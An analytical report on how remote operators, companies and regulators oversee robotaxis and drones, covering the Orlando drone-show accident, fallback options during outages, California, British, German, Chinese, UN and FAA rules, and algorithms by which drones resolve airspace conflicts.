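Drone light shows are centrally controlled, so a single omission on the ground can affect the whole fleet. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes one such case at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, where the company Sky Elements had set out 500 drones weighing about a kilogram each. About five did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show, and restarted the entire fleet. All but two drones then showed green, and the crew removed those two and started the countdown.

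Nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, shifted position as they moved into their first figure, and collided. Dozens fell, and one flew toward the audience and hit a child in the face and chest, seriously injuring the child. The show was also rotated 7 degrees from its intended position, which moves a drone's path by about 12 metres at 100 metres from the centre of rotation. The rotation brought the boundary meant to contain the drones too close to the audience, and a wrong setting (5 metres instead of the company's standard 1) reduced the safety margin further.

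The green lights evidently did not cover the missing file. Checking the drones against one another would not have revealed the problem either, because all of them lacked the same file. Only comparing them with the intended plan could have revealed it. Sky Elements has since proposed more time on site, more pilot training, and a call before each show for the chief pilot or a deputy to confirm that the crew has completed every step. Those are reasonable responses to an error made in a hurry, but they depend on people, and software could block a launch if the file is missing. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not determine a probable cause.

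After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and let the show continue. Pausing it would have taken several steps, and the crew would then have had to bring the airborne drones back along crossing paths. The pilot judged this more dangerous than continuing, and the remaining drones landed without further trouble.

### Stop, pull over, carry on or go home

A vehicle without an answer or a connection has four basic fallbacks.

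| Fallback | What it requires | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Working brakes | On fast or elevated roads, in junctions, in front of an ambulance, or when many cars do it together |
| Pull over | Working sensors and steering, and a free space | On roads without a shoulder, or when many cars want the same spaces |
| Continue with local authority | A sound ADS and a rule that fits the situation | When the ADS or its data is faulty, or when the rule depends on something the car cannot establish |
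| Return to base | A sound ADS, an open route and a working base | When the route crosses the trouble, or the base has lost power too |

Stopping in place is the easiest fallback to build and to defend, because a stationary car seldom hits anything. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, reports the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr's objection that a stop that is right for one car endangers the city's traffic when dozens of cars stop at once. A company that tests its cars one at a time will miss this danger. A drone's equivalent is hovering, which also drains its battery.

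An early version of California's bill SB 1246 gave companies five minutes to move a car that was obstructing traffic if it could still drive, and 30 minutes if it needed staff or a tow truck, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The bill was awaiting a vote on the Assembly floor on 19 August 2026 (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). In the illustration above, the average stop would last more than five minutes once each car drove for less than about 16 minutes between requests. A company could therefore meet the limit for years and then break it with hundreds of cars in one evening.

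Pulling over is usually better when the ADS still works and the car is only waiting for an answer. The car can then wait as long as necessary with little disruption to anyone else. But pulling over is not much use on an elevated road, and a few dozen cars can fill the free kerb space in a busy district.

Recalling vehicles to base works best when done early. Waymo began to recall cars at about 3 p.m., when its own facilities were losing power, and later sent the parked cars back in waves. If it had emptied the district at 3 p.m., two hours before the requests surged, the evening would probably have gone much better. But nobody at Waymo could have known then how long the outage would last, and recalling the fleet at every power cut would make the service unreliable.

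### What it costs to let the car decide

In the blackout, continuing with local authority would have kept most of the cars moving. The price is that some cars would go when an agent would have told them to wait. Suppose that a check lowers the probability of a bad crossing by *δ*, that a bad crossing does harm *L*, that the wait is *w* minutes, and that each minute of standing still does harm *k*. The check is worthwhile only if

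$$\delta L > k\,w$$

On an ordinary day the wait is a few seconds, so even a small gain in safety justifies the check. When the wait reaches ten minutes, the same check may do more harm than good. A car can't work this out alone because it has no information about the length of the queue, but the centre does and could send every car the expected wait, which takes very little data. The harm from standing still also rises as more cars stop, so a car programmed to weigh only its own delay will wait too long.

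The balance also depends on the question. The rule for a dark signal is simple, and the ADS can usually see whose turn it is. At a stopped school bus, *L* is so large that the car should wait.

Local discretion leads to more bad crossings even when *δ* is small. If the check would have prevented one bad crossing per thousand, 7,000 crossings in a day without it would produce seven extra bad ones. Because the cars share one policy, they would also be more likely to repeat the same mistake than different agents would.

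Vehicles given more discretion still need a central connection. California DMV rules require a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area when an emergency official asks, and a car that is out of contact cannot receive that direction.

The company also loses information when a car crosses a junction without requesting confirmation. When a car does request it, a person looks at the junction and the log records whether they agreed with the ADS. Without that record, the company has to learn about a recurring error from its own audits, from complaints or from a crash.

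## Who may control vehicles remotely and who answers for them

During the San Francisco blackout, remote agents told individual cars whether to cross a junction, Waymo suspended its service, the city messaged the companies to keep their cars away from a fire, and the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive. All were trying to direct the same cars, but they had different powers, and the city and the mayor mostly had to act through the company.

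### Six layers of authority

| Layer | What it can do | How fast | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits built into the ADS | Reject a manoeuvre, or stop the vehicle leaving its approved conditions | Milliseconds | The company behind the ADS |
| Remote operator | Answer a question or suggest a path; in remote driving, steer and brake | Seconds | Usually the employer; a remote driver may also answer personally |
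| Company holding the permit | Suspend the service, recall vehicles, close an area to them | Minutes to hours | The company |
| Licensing authority | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | Days to weeks | Seldom the authority; the company still pays for crashes |
| Police and emergency services | Direct traffic on the spot, clear an area, report a violation | At once in person, minutes through the company | The company, if its vehicles disobey |
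| International vehicle rules | Set conditions for approving a type of vehicle | Years | The manufacturer, once a country applies the rules |

Layers further from the vehicle can usually affect more vehicles but take longer to act. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, on 24 October 2023, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. That may be quick for a regulator, but it would be too slow to help in a blackout.

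Regulators and dispatchers have no direct link to a car, so they send instructions through the company. If the company's own systems fail, as they seem to have done in Wuhan, regulators and dispatchers can't reach the car either. Only the ADS and anyone standing next to the car can then act.

Responsibility for a vehicle can mean paying for damage, losing a permit or facing prosecution, and different parties may face each. If a remote agent's wrong answer leads a car to injure someone, the agent's employer will normally pay, because employers are liable for what their staff do at work. The regulator will act against the permit holder. Prosecution is hardest, because most driving offences require a driver, and an agent who only answered a question was not driving the car.

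### California puts the duty on the company

California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer that provides remote support to deployed vehicles must meet the state's testing requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Because the duty falls on the manufacturer, it applies wherever the remote staff work, and California can enforce it without pursuing an individual in the Philippines.

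California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a mark-up from January, three months before adoption, defines remote assistants and remote drivers. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, and can revise its goals. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving task in real time, and must hold the right class of licence for the vehicle. A Tesla employee who steers a stuck car would clearly be a remote driver. An agent who uses Waymo's tool for prompting a car forward at 2 miles per hour might be one too, since the definition covers performing part of the task.

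The deployment rules also require a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot operate autonomously outside their operational design domain (the places, speeds and weather for which it designed them). A remote assistant should therefore be unable to send a car beyond its approved area in autonomous mode, even if that were the best way around a fire.

To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer must also show that it could pay court judgments for injury, death or damage caused by its vehicles. For testing, it must show that it could pay $5 million in such judgments. Under the January text, anyone who controls the company or is under common control with it also counts as a manufacturer, which would seem to include a parent company such as Alphabet.

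California requires companies to disclose more about remote help than they told Senator Markey. Their safety case, the argument that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, must describe what triggers a request, how long the response takes, and the average and maximum delays between vehicle and agent. It must also describe the tests showing that the operation can cope with those delays. This list in the January text sets no maximum delay, so the DMV has to judge each company's figure. Aurora and Tesla, which did not tell the senator their delays, would have to report them to the DMV if they applied to run driverless vehicles in California.

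The operational data submitted with an application are less revealing. For a driverless service, they cover miles driven, collisions, braking events and immobilisations, but not how often a remote human changed the vehicle's plan. The January text defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active travel lane that ends only when a person, at the scene or remotely, drives the vehicle. A car that blocks a junction for eleven minutes, gets an answer from the remote centre and drives on would not count. Fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in the blackout could count, because the cars drove on by themselves after the rest. A company could overload its remote centre every month and still report very few immobilisations.

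The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. During the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers spent an average of five minutes on each call to Waymo. To meet a 30-second limit that evening, Waymo would probably have needed staff who only handled these calls.

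Officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. Automotive Fleet's *California Adopts Sweeping New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* says the company has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. The January mark-up appears to have softened this duty. The earlier wording banned autonomous vehicles from the area until the agency reopened it, while the newer wording requires the company to direct its fleet. A company could therefore comply by issuing the direction within two minutes, even if some of its vehicles remained stuck in the area.

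Police in California can now report a driverless car for a traffic violation. The officer issues the notice to the manufacturer, not the remote agent, even if the agent's answer caused the violation. The DMV can then investigate and impose sanctions, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These limits are probably more useful than revocation, which a regulator will hesitate to use because it is so drastic. For example, if a company's remote centre cannot keep up, the DMV could limit the size of its fleet until it can.

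An officer's instruction may have to pass through an agent to an ADS that can reject it. For driverless heavy trucks, the January text requires the remote assistant or remote driver to follow first responders' directions at a detour, but it cannot make the ADS accept their advice. Particle News also lists a manual override that first responders can reach. In Austin, the car blocking the ambulance moved only when a police officer drove it, so a control inside the car can help more than a faster phone line.

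### Britain, Germany and China

Under section 1 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Remote assistance like Waymo's, in which agents answer requests but do not monitor the car, fits that definition. A service whose remote staff watched each car, ready to brake, would not count as autonomous, although it might well be safer.

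The Act also divides responsibility between an authorised self-driving entity, which answers for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator. On trips with no "user-in-charge", meaning nobody on board in a position to take over, the operator must ensure that someone detects problems and responds to them. If the school bus incident had happened in London, the self-driving entity would have been responsible for a faulty reading of the bus's lights, and the operator for a wrong answer from an agent. Waymo would presumably hold both roles. The division matters more when a taxi firm runs cars whose ADS comes from another company, because each could otherwise blame the other.

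Either company can face fines and compliance orders, and it is a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or falsify it. An injured person doesn't have to work out which company was at fault, because under an earlier act, from 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Much of the 2024 Act depends on further regulations, and in June 2025 the government scheduled full implementation for the second half of 2027.

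Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required vehicles with autonomous driving functions to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres but does not have to watch it continuously. When the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor assesses and may approve. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself in a minimal risk condition.

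The American companies promise that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice, while German law requires vehicles to be able to do so. Both safeguards fail when the vehicle doesn't recognise the danger. The German procedure might still have helped in Austin, because the supervisor would have had to assess a specific manoeuvre, driving past a bus with its stop arms out, rather than only answer a yes-or-no question about the bus's signals.

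The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, is liable for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault, up to a statutory limit. The technical supervisor is not the driver and is personally liable only for their own fault. The compulsory insurance must cover that liability.

Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, a five-year trial that began on 1 December 2025. Under this ordinance, the remote person is the driver and has a driver's duties. Germany therefore has no single category of "remote operator", and a company that wants its staff both to advise vehicles and to steer them remotely must satisfy two sets of rules. Companies would have good reason to limit staff to advising, even when steering would clear the road sooner, because a supervisor has fewer personal duties than a driver.

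China has been preparing a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the UN proposal and the meetings on it, China's representative said in January that the standard was based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The standard reportedly requires the vehicle to reach safety by itself when remote help fails. After Wuhan, this requirement matters most, though it would not help if the fault was in the cars' own safety check. Such a rule should also define safety in terms of the road and the fleet, because stopping in a lane on an elevated road is a poor response to a failure, even if it deals with the failure locally.

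### What the United Nations adopted in June

The vote of 24 June 2026 covered two texts with similar content but different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. It applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies the second text as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must consider it through its normal lawmaking process, but the regulation has no force there until the country adopts it. Canada is expected to update its standards in the coming years, according to the law firm. The United States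 announced in January that it would publish the draft for comment.

Regulation No. 185 is legally still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notice to the parties is dated 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. If adopted, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the start date at roughly a month after the vote, which cannot be right for this regulation.

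Both texts require the manufacturer to show that the ADS drives at least as well as a competent human, and to keep monitoring it after approval. They contain much less about the person connected to the vehicle remotely. The draft of Regulation No. 185 contained 19 references to "remote", according to a submission summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The draft defined only remote termination, which means disabling the ADS's features from a distance until someone lifts the order.

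The gap survived the vote. The June changes to the draft, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists them, mostly corrected numbers and brackets, with some amendments on fallback and data recording. In October, Britain was still proposing that the working group agree on its terms. The British paper, in the collection that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) maintains, sorts remote support into four categories:

| Category | What the distant person does | Who performs the driving task |
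|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables ADS features until someone rescinds the order | Nobody, once the vehicle has stopped |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The ADS |
| Remote assistance | Provides information | The ADS |
| Remote driving | Drives the vehicle | The distant person |

Remote termination, an order to disable the ADS, is useful when the software is dangerous, but sending that order to a whole fleet could leave hundreds of cars standing in the road. Another British paper, from September, raises open questions about what should happen after such a stop, including which features the system should deactivate.

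An approval authority can examine how a vehicle brakes, but without agreed definitions it has no common test for how much the vehicle may rely on remote staff. Other countries will have to recognise the approval, though they can still set their own conditions for running a taxi service. Two countries could therefore accept the same car but disagree about whether its remote staff need driving licences.

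Work on a second version has begun. The working group had listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version left out. In Sydney in October, the group discussed a plan for 2026 to 2028. It scheduled the first meeting of the new phase for December in The Hague. Britain suggests first settling the definitions in a supplement that adds no requirements, and then considering rules for how an ADS should perform when expected remote support does not arrive. This order is sensible, but companies will probably have built many more remote centres before any international requirement applies to them.

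### One coordinator and many drones

American drone law is moving from rules for individual pilots to rules for companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its proposed Part 108 on 7 August 2025 to make flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight routine. Companies now need case-by-case waivers for many of these flights. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* says the proposal would let qualified operators fly without them.

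The company would have most of the duties. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, lists tailored training, detailed records, checks that staff are qualified and fit for duty, and policies on cybersecurity. Some staff would also have to pass a security assessment by the Transportation Security Administration. Under the proposal, an operations supervisor would be in charge of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee individual flights. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, because the drones would largely fly themselves.

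One coordinator could therefore oversee several drones at once. The proposal limits the size of some fleets by type of authorisation. A package delivery operator could have up to 100 active drones under the simpler permit but would need a more demanding certificate for larger operations. Limiting fleet size is a poor substitute for limiting how many drones may need one person at the same moment. If a coordinator oversees 20 drones and each needs a minute of attention once an hour, the coordinator is busy a third of the time. But if a storm makes all 20 need that minute at once, the last drone waits 19 minutes, which is too long if it has ten minutes of battery left. A high ratio of drones to coordinators is acceptable only if every drone can find a safe landing place without help.

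The most contested provision of the proposal would, in certain circumstances, require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to Part 108 drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions near airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Giving drones priority would reverse a basic rule of the air (DroneXL, 2026). A small drone and the pilot of an aircraft that broadcasts nothing cannot easily see each other, and only the pilot is risking their life. The FAA reopened its consultation on the provision in January 2026.

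The rule is late by most measures. DroneXL gives 1 February 2026 as the deadline under a presidential order of June 2025, and DLA Piper gives 2 April, apparently because they count the same 240 days from different events. A separate law set a deadline of 7 December 2026. The final text went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, according to Ryan. That text is not public, so everything above describes the proposal, and the final rule may differ. Review there can also end without publication. An earlier draft reached the office under President Biden and went back to the FAA unpublished, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

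### Whether every company should follow the same operator standard

For cars, the United States has no federal counterpart to Part 108's rules on remote staff. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its automated driving guidance, which may include a chapter on remote assistance and operational oversight. Comments close on 31 July 2027 at the earliest, and the guidance will be voluntary. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced on 31 March that he would soon introduce a bill to set standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and connection delay, and for what companies must report.

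One argument for a uniform standard is that the public shares the road with these vehicles but cannot choose which company's agents are helping them. Each company currently decides how much delay is safe and how well to train its staff, and a company that spends less on reducing delay and training staff can run a cheaper service. The definition of remote driving may also change when a car crosses a state line.

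The objection is that the practice is too young to standardise, and Waymo's experience partly supports it. A regulator writing rules when Waymo's service was small might well have made the company's confirmation checks at dark signals compulsory. The disruption during the blackout would then have been worse, and Waymo would have needed a change in the law before sending out the update that reduced the requests. The kinds of help vehicles need also change quickly. Unusual static obstacles dominated Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but not in 2026, so a training syllabus based on the 2022 requests would have prepared its agents for the wrong work.

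This objection is strong against rules that prescribe a method but weak against rules that prescribe a result. Markey's proposed standards include both kinds. A rule on where agents work would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because that answer came from an agent in Michigan. A single limit on delay would apply equally to a person answering a question for a stopped car and a person steering, who needs a much faster connection.

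For remote driving, a regulator could limit the distance that a vehicle travels before the driver's response to something new can take effect. If that distance may not exceed *D*, the highest permitted speed is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{D}{t_{\text{out}} + t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{back}}}$$

If *D* is 3 metres, the reaction time is one second and the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, the car could travel at up to 2 metres per second, or about 4.5 miles per hour. Cutting the delay to 100 milliseconds each way would raise the limit to 5.6 miles per hour. A company could choose its own network, and improving it would allow its cars to go faster. At Tesla's cap of 10 miles per hour, the car covers nearly 4.5 metres during the person's reaction time alone, so no network could meet a 3-metre limit at that speed. The right value of *D* is open to argument, but the relationship between speed, delay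 and distance will not change as the industry matures.

Remote assistance needs a different kind of rule, because its errors are mostly in judgement. A regulator could require every vehicle to reach a place where it does not block traffic when no remote agent answers, and require companies to test this with many vehicles at once. Such a rule would be close to the second stage of the British proposal, and would leave companies free to decide how many agents to hire and what those agents should see.

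Common definitions are worth having now, even though they can also become outdated and companies may design tools that fall just outside them. A regulator could answer May Mobility's objection that no standard measure exists by defining a session in which a human changed the vehicle's plan and requiring every company to count such sessions. The count would show how many disagreements each fleet could learn from, though not whether the human was right.

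## How vehicles and drones settle conflicts with one another

When two vehicles need the same stretch of road or air, a central server can decide which goes first, the vehicles can negotiate, or their companies can compare plans in advance. The order is harder to settle when the vehicles belong to different companies. Rules about remote operators don't settle it, because they determine who commands a single vehicle.

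Suppose a drone carrying a blood sample flies east from a clinic to a hospital, while a drone carrying a parcel flies north from a warehouse. Both fly at 15 metres per second, 60 metres above the ground. Their paths cross over a canal, and both would reach the crossing point at 10:05.

### A server that grants or refuses a crossing

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone designed a central method for controlling road junctions and described it in full in 2008. A program called the intersection manager replaces the traffic lights and records which car has reserved which part of the junction at which moment. An approaching car sends a reservation request. According to *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024), the manager then simulates the car's path through the junction and compares it with the existing reservations. If the path is free, the manager confirms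 the request and the car tries to arrive at the reserved time. Otherwise the car has to try again later.

A car at the back of a queue could reserve space that the car in front of it needs. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes a safeguard. When the manager refuses a request, it records the car's distance from the junction, then rejects requests from cars further back in that lane until it has confirmed one from nearer the front.

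The same method works for the canal if the server treats the crossing as a block of air that one drone can reserve for ten seconds. The blood drone requests 10:05:00, and the server confirms. The parcel drone requests the same time, and the server refuses. The parcel drone then requests 10:05:10, gets a confirmation, and slows from 15 to 13 metres per second for the last kilometre. The exchange takes six messages. The parcel drone yields because its request arrived second; the basic version of the method does not take cargo into account.

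Losing any of these messages causes delay but no collision, because a drone may not enter without a confirmation. If the blood drone's confirmation goes missing, for example, the server reserves the airspace for ten seconds while that drone waits outside, and needlessly refuses the parcel drone. This safeguard only works for vehicles that can wait. A car can stop at the line and a drone with rotors can hover, but a fixed-wing drone has to circle, which takes up more airspace. If the server itself fails, every vehicle waits.

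### Drones that bid against each other

Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published the consensus-based bundle algorithm in 2009. It lets a group of robots share out tasks without a server. Each robot greedily picks tasks and then resolves conflicts by negotiating with its neighbours, phases that *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022) applies to drones. In more detail, the steps are:

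1. Each drone builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle. It keeps adding the task that would bring it the most extra value, as long as its bid beats the highest bid it knows of.
2. It sends its neighbours a record of the highest bid and the winner for each task.
3. Each drone compares the records it receives with its own and keeps the higher bid. A fixed rule, such as the lower serial number, breaks ties.
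4. A drone that finds it has lost a task drops that task and everything it added afterwards, because those later bids assumed that it would do the earlier task. It then returns to the first step.

The process ends when the records stop changing. The algorithm allocates tasks rather than rights of way, so to use it at the canal we have to treat each ten-second slot as a task and let each drone win only one. The values below are invented.

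| | Slot at 10:05:00 | Slot at 10:05:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood drone | 10 | 6 |
| Parcel drone | 8 | 7 |

The blood drone bids 10 for the early slot, the parcel drone bids 8, and they send each other their bids. Because its bid is lower, the parcel drone gives up the early slot, bids 7 for the later one and sends that bid. It would yield the early slot even if it had sent its bid first.

The algorithm guarantees at least half the total value of the best possible allocation. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) gives the condition, which is that the value of adding a task must never rise because of other tasks already in the allocation. For a drone with a bundle *b*, a possible task *j* and any further tasks *b′*, this means

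$$\text{gain}(j \mid b) \;\geq\; \text{gain}(j \mid b \cup b')$$

Half of the best possible total is a weak guarantee, and simple cases can come close to that minimum. For example, the blood drone might value the early slot at 10 and the later one at 9, while the parcel drone values them at 9 and 0 because its battery will not last until the later slot. The blood drone wins the early slot, for a total of 10, whereas swapping the slots would have given 18. The result meets the guarantee, but the parcel drone has to land.

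Ordinary deliveries can easily break the condition. A drone that has agreed to fly to a distant village can serve a second address there with little extra travel, so having the first task makes the second more valuable. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the drones may fail to agree at all.

A lost message is more dangerous when drones settle conflicts directly than when they use a server. A drone that receives no reply from a server is not allowed to enter, but a drone that receives no bid from another drone proceeds as if it had no competitor. If the blood drone's bid never reaches the parcel drone, the parcel drone takes the early slot. The blood drone takes it too, and both arrive at 10:05:00.

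Other drones can help by passing bids on. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes a single-task version of the auction in which a robot may forward updates it learned from others. A message releasing a task cannot erase a stronger competing claim, which protects against releases that arrive late. However, the robots transmit only changes to their records, so if a message is lost, the change it carried could remain unknown to other robots unless the software sends it again. Acknowledgements reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because the last acknowledgement can also be lost.

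### When one drone sends false messages

Negotiation also relies on every drone sending the same information to everyone. A faulty or hacked drone might give different neighbours different answers. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved how many such "liars" a group can tolerate. If the participants cannot sign their messages in a way that others can check, *n* units can reach agreement despite *f* liars only if

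$$n \geq 3f + 1$$

Three drones therefore cannot be sure of agreeing if one of them sends false messages. Suppose the blood drone announces its slot to the parcel drone and a nearby camera drone. The parcel drone receives "early" from the blood drone, but the camera drone reports having received "late". Either the camera drone is misreporting the announcement, or the blood drone sent the two of them different slots. The parcel drone receives identical messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which drone is at fault. If it accepts the announcement, a faulty blood drone can leave the other two with different crossing schedules. If it accepts the report, a faulty camera drone can make it reject a correct announcement.

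Adding a fourth drone solves the problem when only one drone sends false messages. If that is the camera drone, the parcel drone still receives "early" from two of three sources. If it is the blood drone, the other three accurately relay what they received to one another, so they all have the same three messages and follow the same majority. A group of ten drones can tolerate three that send false messages.

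If drones signed their announcements, the camera drone could not alter the blood drone's announcement, and the blood drone would expose itself by signing two that contradicted each other. The group would then need fewer honest drones to reach agreement. But neither signatures nor more honest drones would stop a drone from bidding a million for every slot, because the group can agree on what a drone bid even when the bid is dishonest.

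### Flight plans that companies compare before take-off

Competing drone operators are unlikely to let a rival's server manage their flights, and their drones may have no common radio link. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548, specifies a federated system in which each operator uses a service provider and the providers exchange flight plans. A plan consists of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, large enough to allow for wind and navigation errors.

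Suppose the blood drone's provider has already registered its plan. The parcel drone's provider queries a discovery service, a shared directory of who has plans where, and the service replies that another provider has a plan nearby. The parcel drone's provider requests the details directly from that provider and receives the blocks, along with a version number that changes whenever the plan does. It finds an overlap over the canal and delays the parcel drone's departure by a minute. It then submits the new plan to the discovery service with the version number, to prove that it checked against the current plan, and the service accepts.

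The parcel drone yields because the other flight was planned first, which is the rule between flights of equal priority where the regulator forbids overlaps. A lower-priority flight has to plan around a higher-priority one, so a regulator could put blood samples ahead of parcels. By design, the F3548 standard covers how to detect conflicts but not how to resolve them, so the provider can choose a delay, a higher route or a detour.

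If the blood drone's provider never answers, the parcel drone's provider has no version number to submit. InterUSS, the open-source project that maintains the discovery software, tests this case by submitting a plan without the number and checking that the service rejects it and returns the conflicting plans. The parcel drone waits on the ground, where it is safest.

The protection is weaker once the drones are in the air. Suppose a gust pushes the blood drone out of its blocks at 10:04. Its provider marks the flight as nonconforming, adds a block covering the area where the drone might go, and notifies the parcel drone's provider. If that notification is lost, the parcel drone keeps following a plan that was clear when the service accepted it. It doesn't need a confirmation to keep flying, so the lost notification doesn't make it wait.

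The discovery service is central in that all the providers in a region rely on a single logical record. But that record contains only each plan's approximate location and how to contact its provider, and no single company has to own it. Rios (2024) explains in the NASA paper *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* that several organisations can host synchronised copies, partly for robustness and partly so that nobody had to "pick a winner" to run the service. Two regions with separate records would be harder to coordinate. Rios compares this to prisoners in different cells playing chess by calling out their moves and tracking them on separate boards.

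### Who runs the shared parts in Europe and the United States

In Europe, U-space is the set of services for managing drones in airspace that a country designates for this purpose. Service providers authorise flight plans before departure, as *Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space* (2023) describes, and remove overlaps between the plans at that stage. All providers rely on common information services, which European Union Regulation 2021/664 requires a country to make available in each U-space airspace. These services publish the airspace's boundaries, its restrictions and the list of certified providers. A country may appoint a single certified body to supply this information, but that body does not authorise flights.

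The FAA's proposed Part 146, a companion to the Part 108 rules for operators, covers the companies that supply the services, called automated data service providers. At present, such a company can serve drone operators only after receiving an FAA letter of acceptance for specific waivers, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). Companies that detect conflicts between plans must also submit a report from an accepted testing system, under the FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*. Under Part 146, the FAA would instead certify each company and authorise each of its services, according to Crowell's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

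The table compares the two systems, assuming that American providers continue to use F3548.

| Function | Europe's U-space | Proposed American system |
|---|---|---|
| Approving providers | Central: aviation authorities | Central: the FAA |
| Publishing airspace restrictions | Central where a country appoints one body | Authorised bodies, through one or more providers |
| Finding out who has plans nearby | Shared: providers exchange data | Shared: a discovery service with several hosts |
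| Checking a plan for conflicts | Shared: each provider checks its own customers' flights | Shared: each provider checks its own customers' flights |
| Avoiding an imminent collision | Local: the drone or its pilot | Local: the drone or its operator |

Europe's single information body gives every provider the same map, but an error in that map affects every flight in the airspace. In the American system, the common record would depend more on companies that compete with one another. The proposed American rule would require most operations to use a provider to stay separated from other drones, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). If other providers registered their plans first, a provider's customers could therefore lose access to the airspace. F3548 sets no requirements for fair access, and only makes providers log data that could inform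 such requirements later.

### Delay, throughput and solution quality in simulation

There seems to be no study that runs all three designs on the same traffic. Researchers have tested each design separately, mostly in simulation.

In Dresner and Stone's simulations, the intersection manager drastically reduced delays compared with ordinary traffic lights. But the simulated traffic was balanced and fully autonomous, unlike traffic on city streets. The 2020 survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* also found that the field had no agreed test scenario, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

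The bundle algorithm also has stronger competitors. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tested a method in which robots bid for groups of neighbouring tasks instead of single ones. On computer-generated problems, its solutions were closer to the best possible than the bundle algorithm's by a median of roughly 13 to 16 percentage points, and it needed fewer rounds of messages. This fits the example of the two addresses in one village, where bidding for each address separately misses the value of a shared trip. The comparison didn't measure which method would keep drones further apart.

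*UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) describes a simulation of the federated design at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with two providers operating in one city. A sudden airspace closure, such as for a VIP visit, forces 40 planned flights to replan. At the same moment, a drone already in the air drifts off its plan. It has 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted before it must declare a contingency, and it may then have to end its flight early.

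The version numbers that make the system safe also slow it down under this load. Whenever one provider registers a plan, the other's check may become out of date and have to start again, up to five times. When all 40 flights replanned within 30 seconds, the 95th-percentile check time was nearly 30 seconds. That would use up almost half of the airborne drone's time before anyone had calculated a new route or sent it. As in the San Francisco blackout, one event made many vehicles need the same resource at once.

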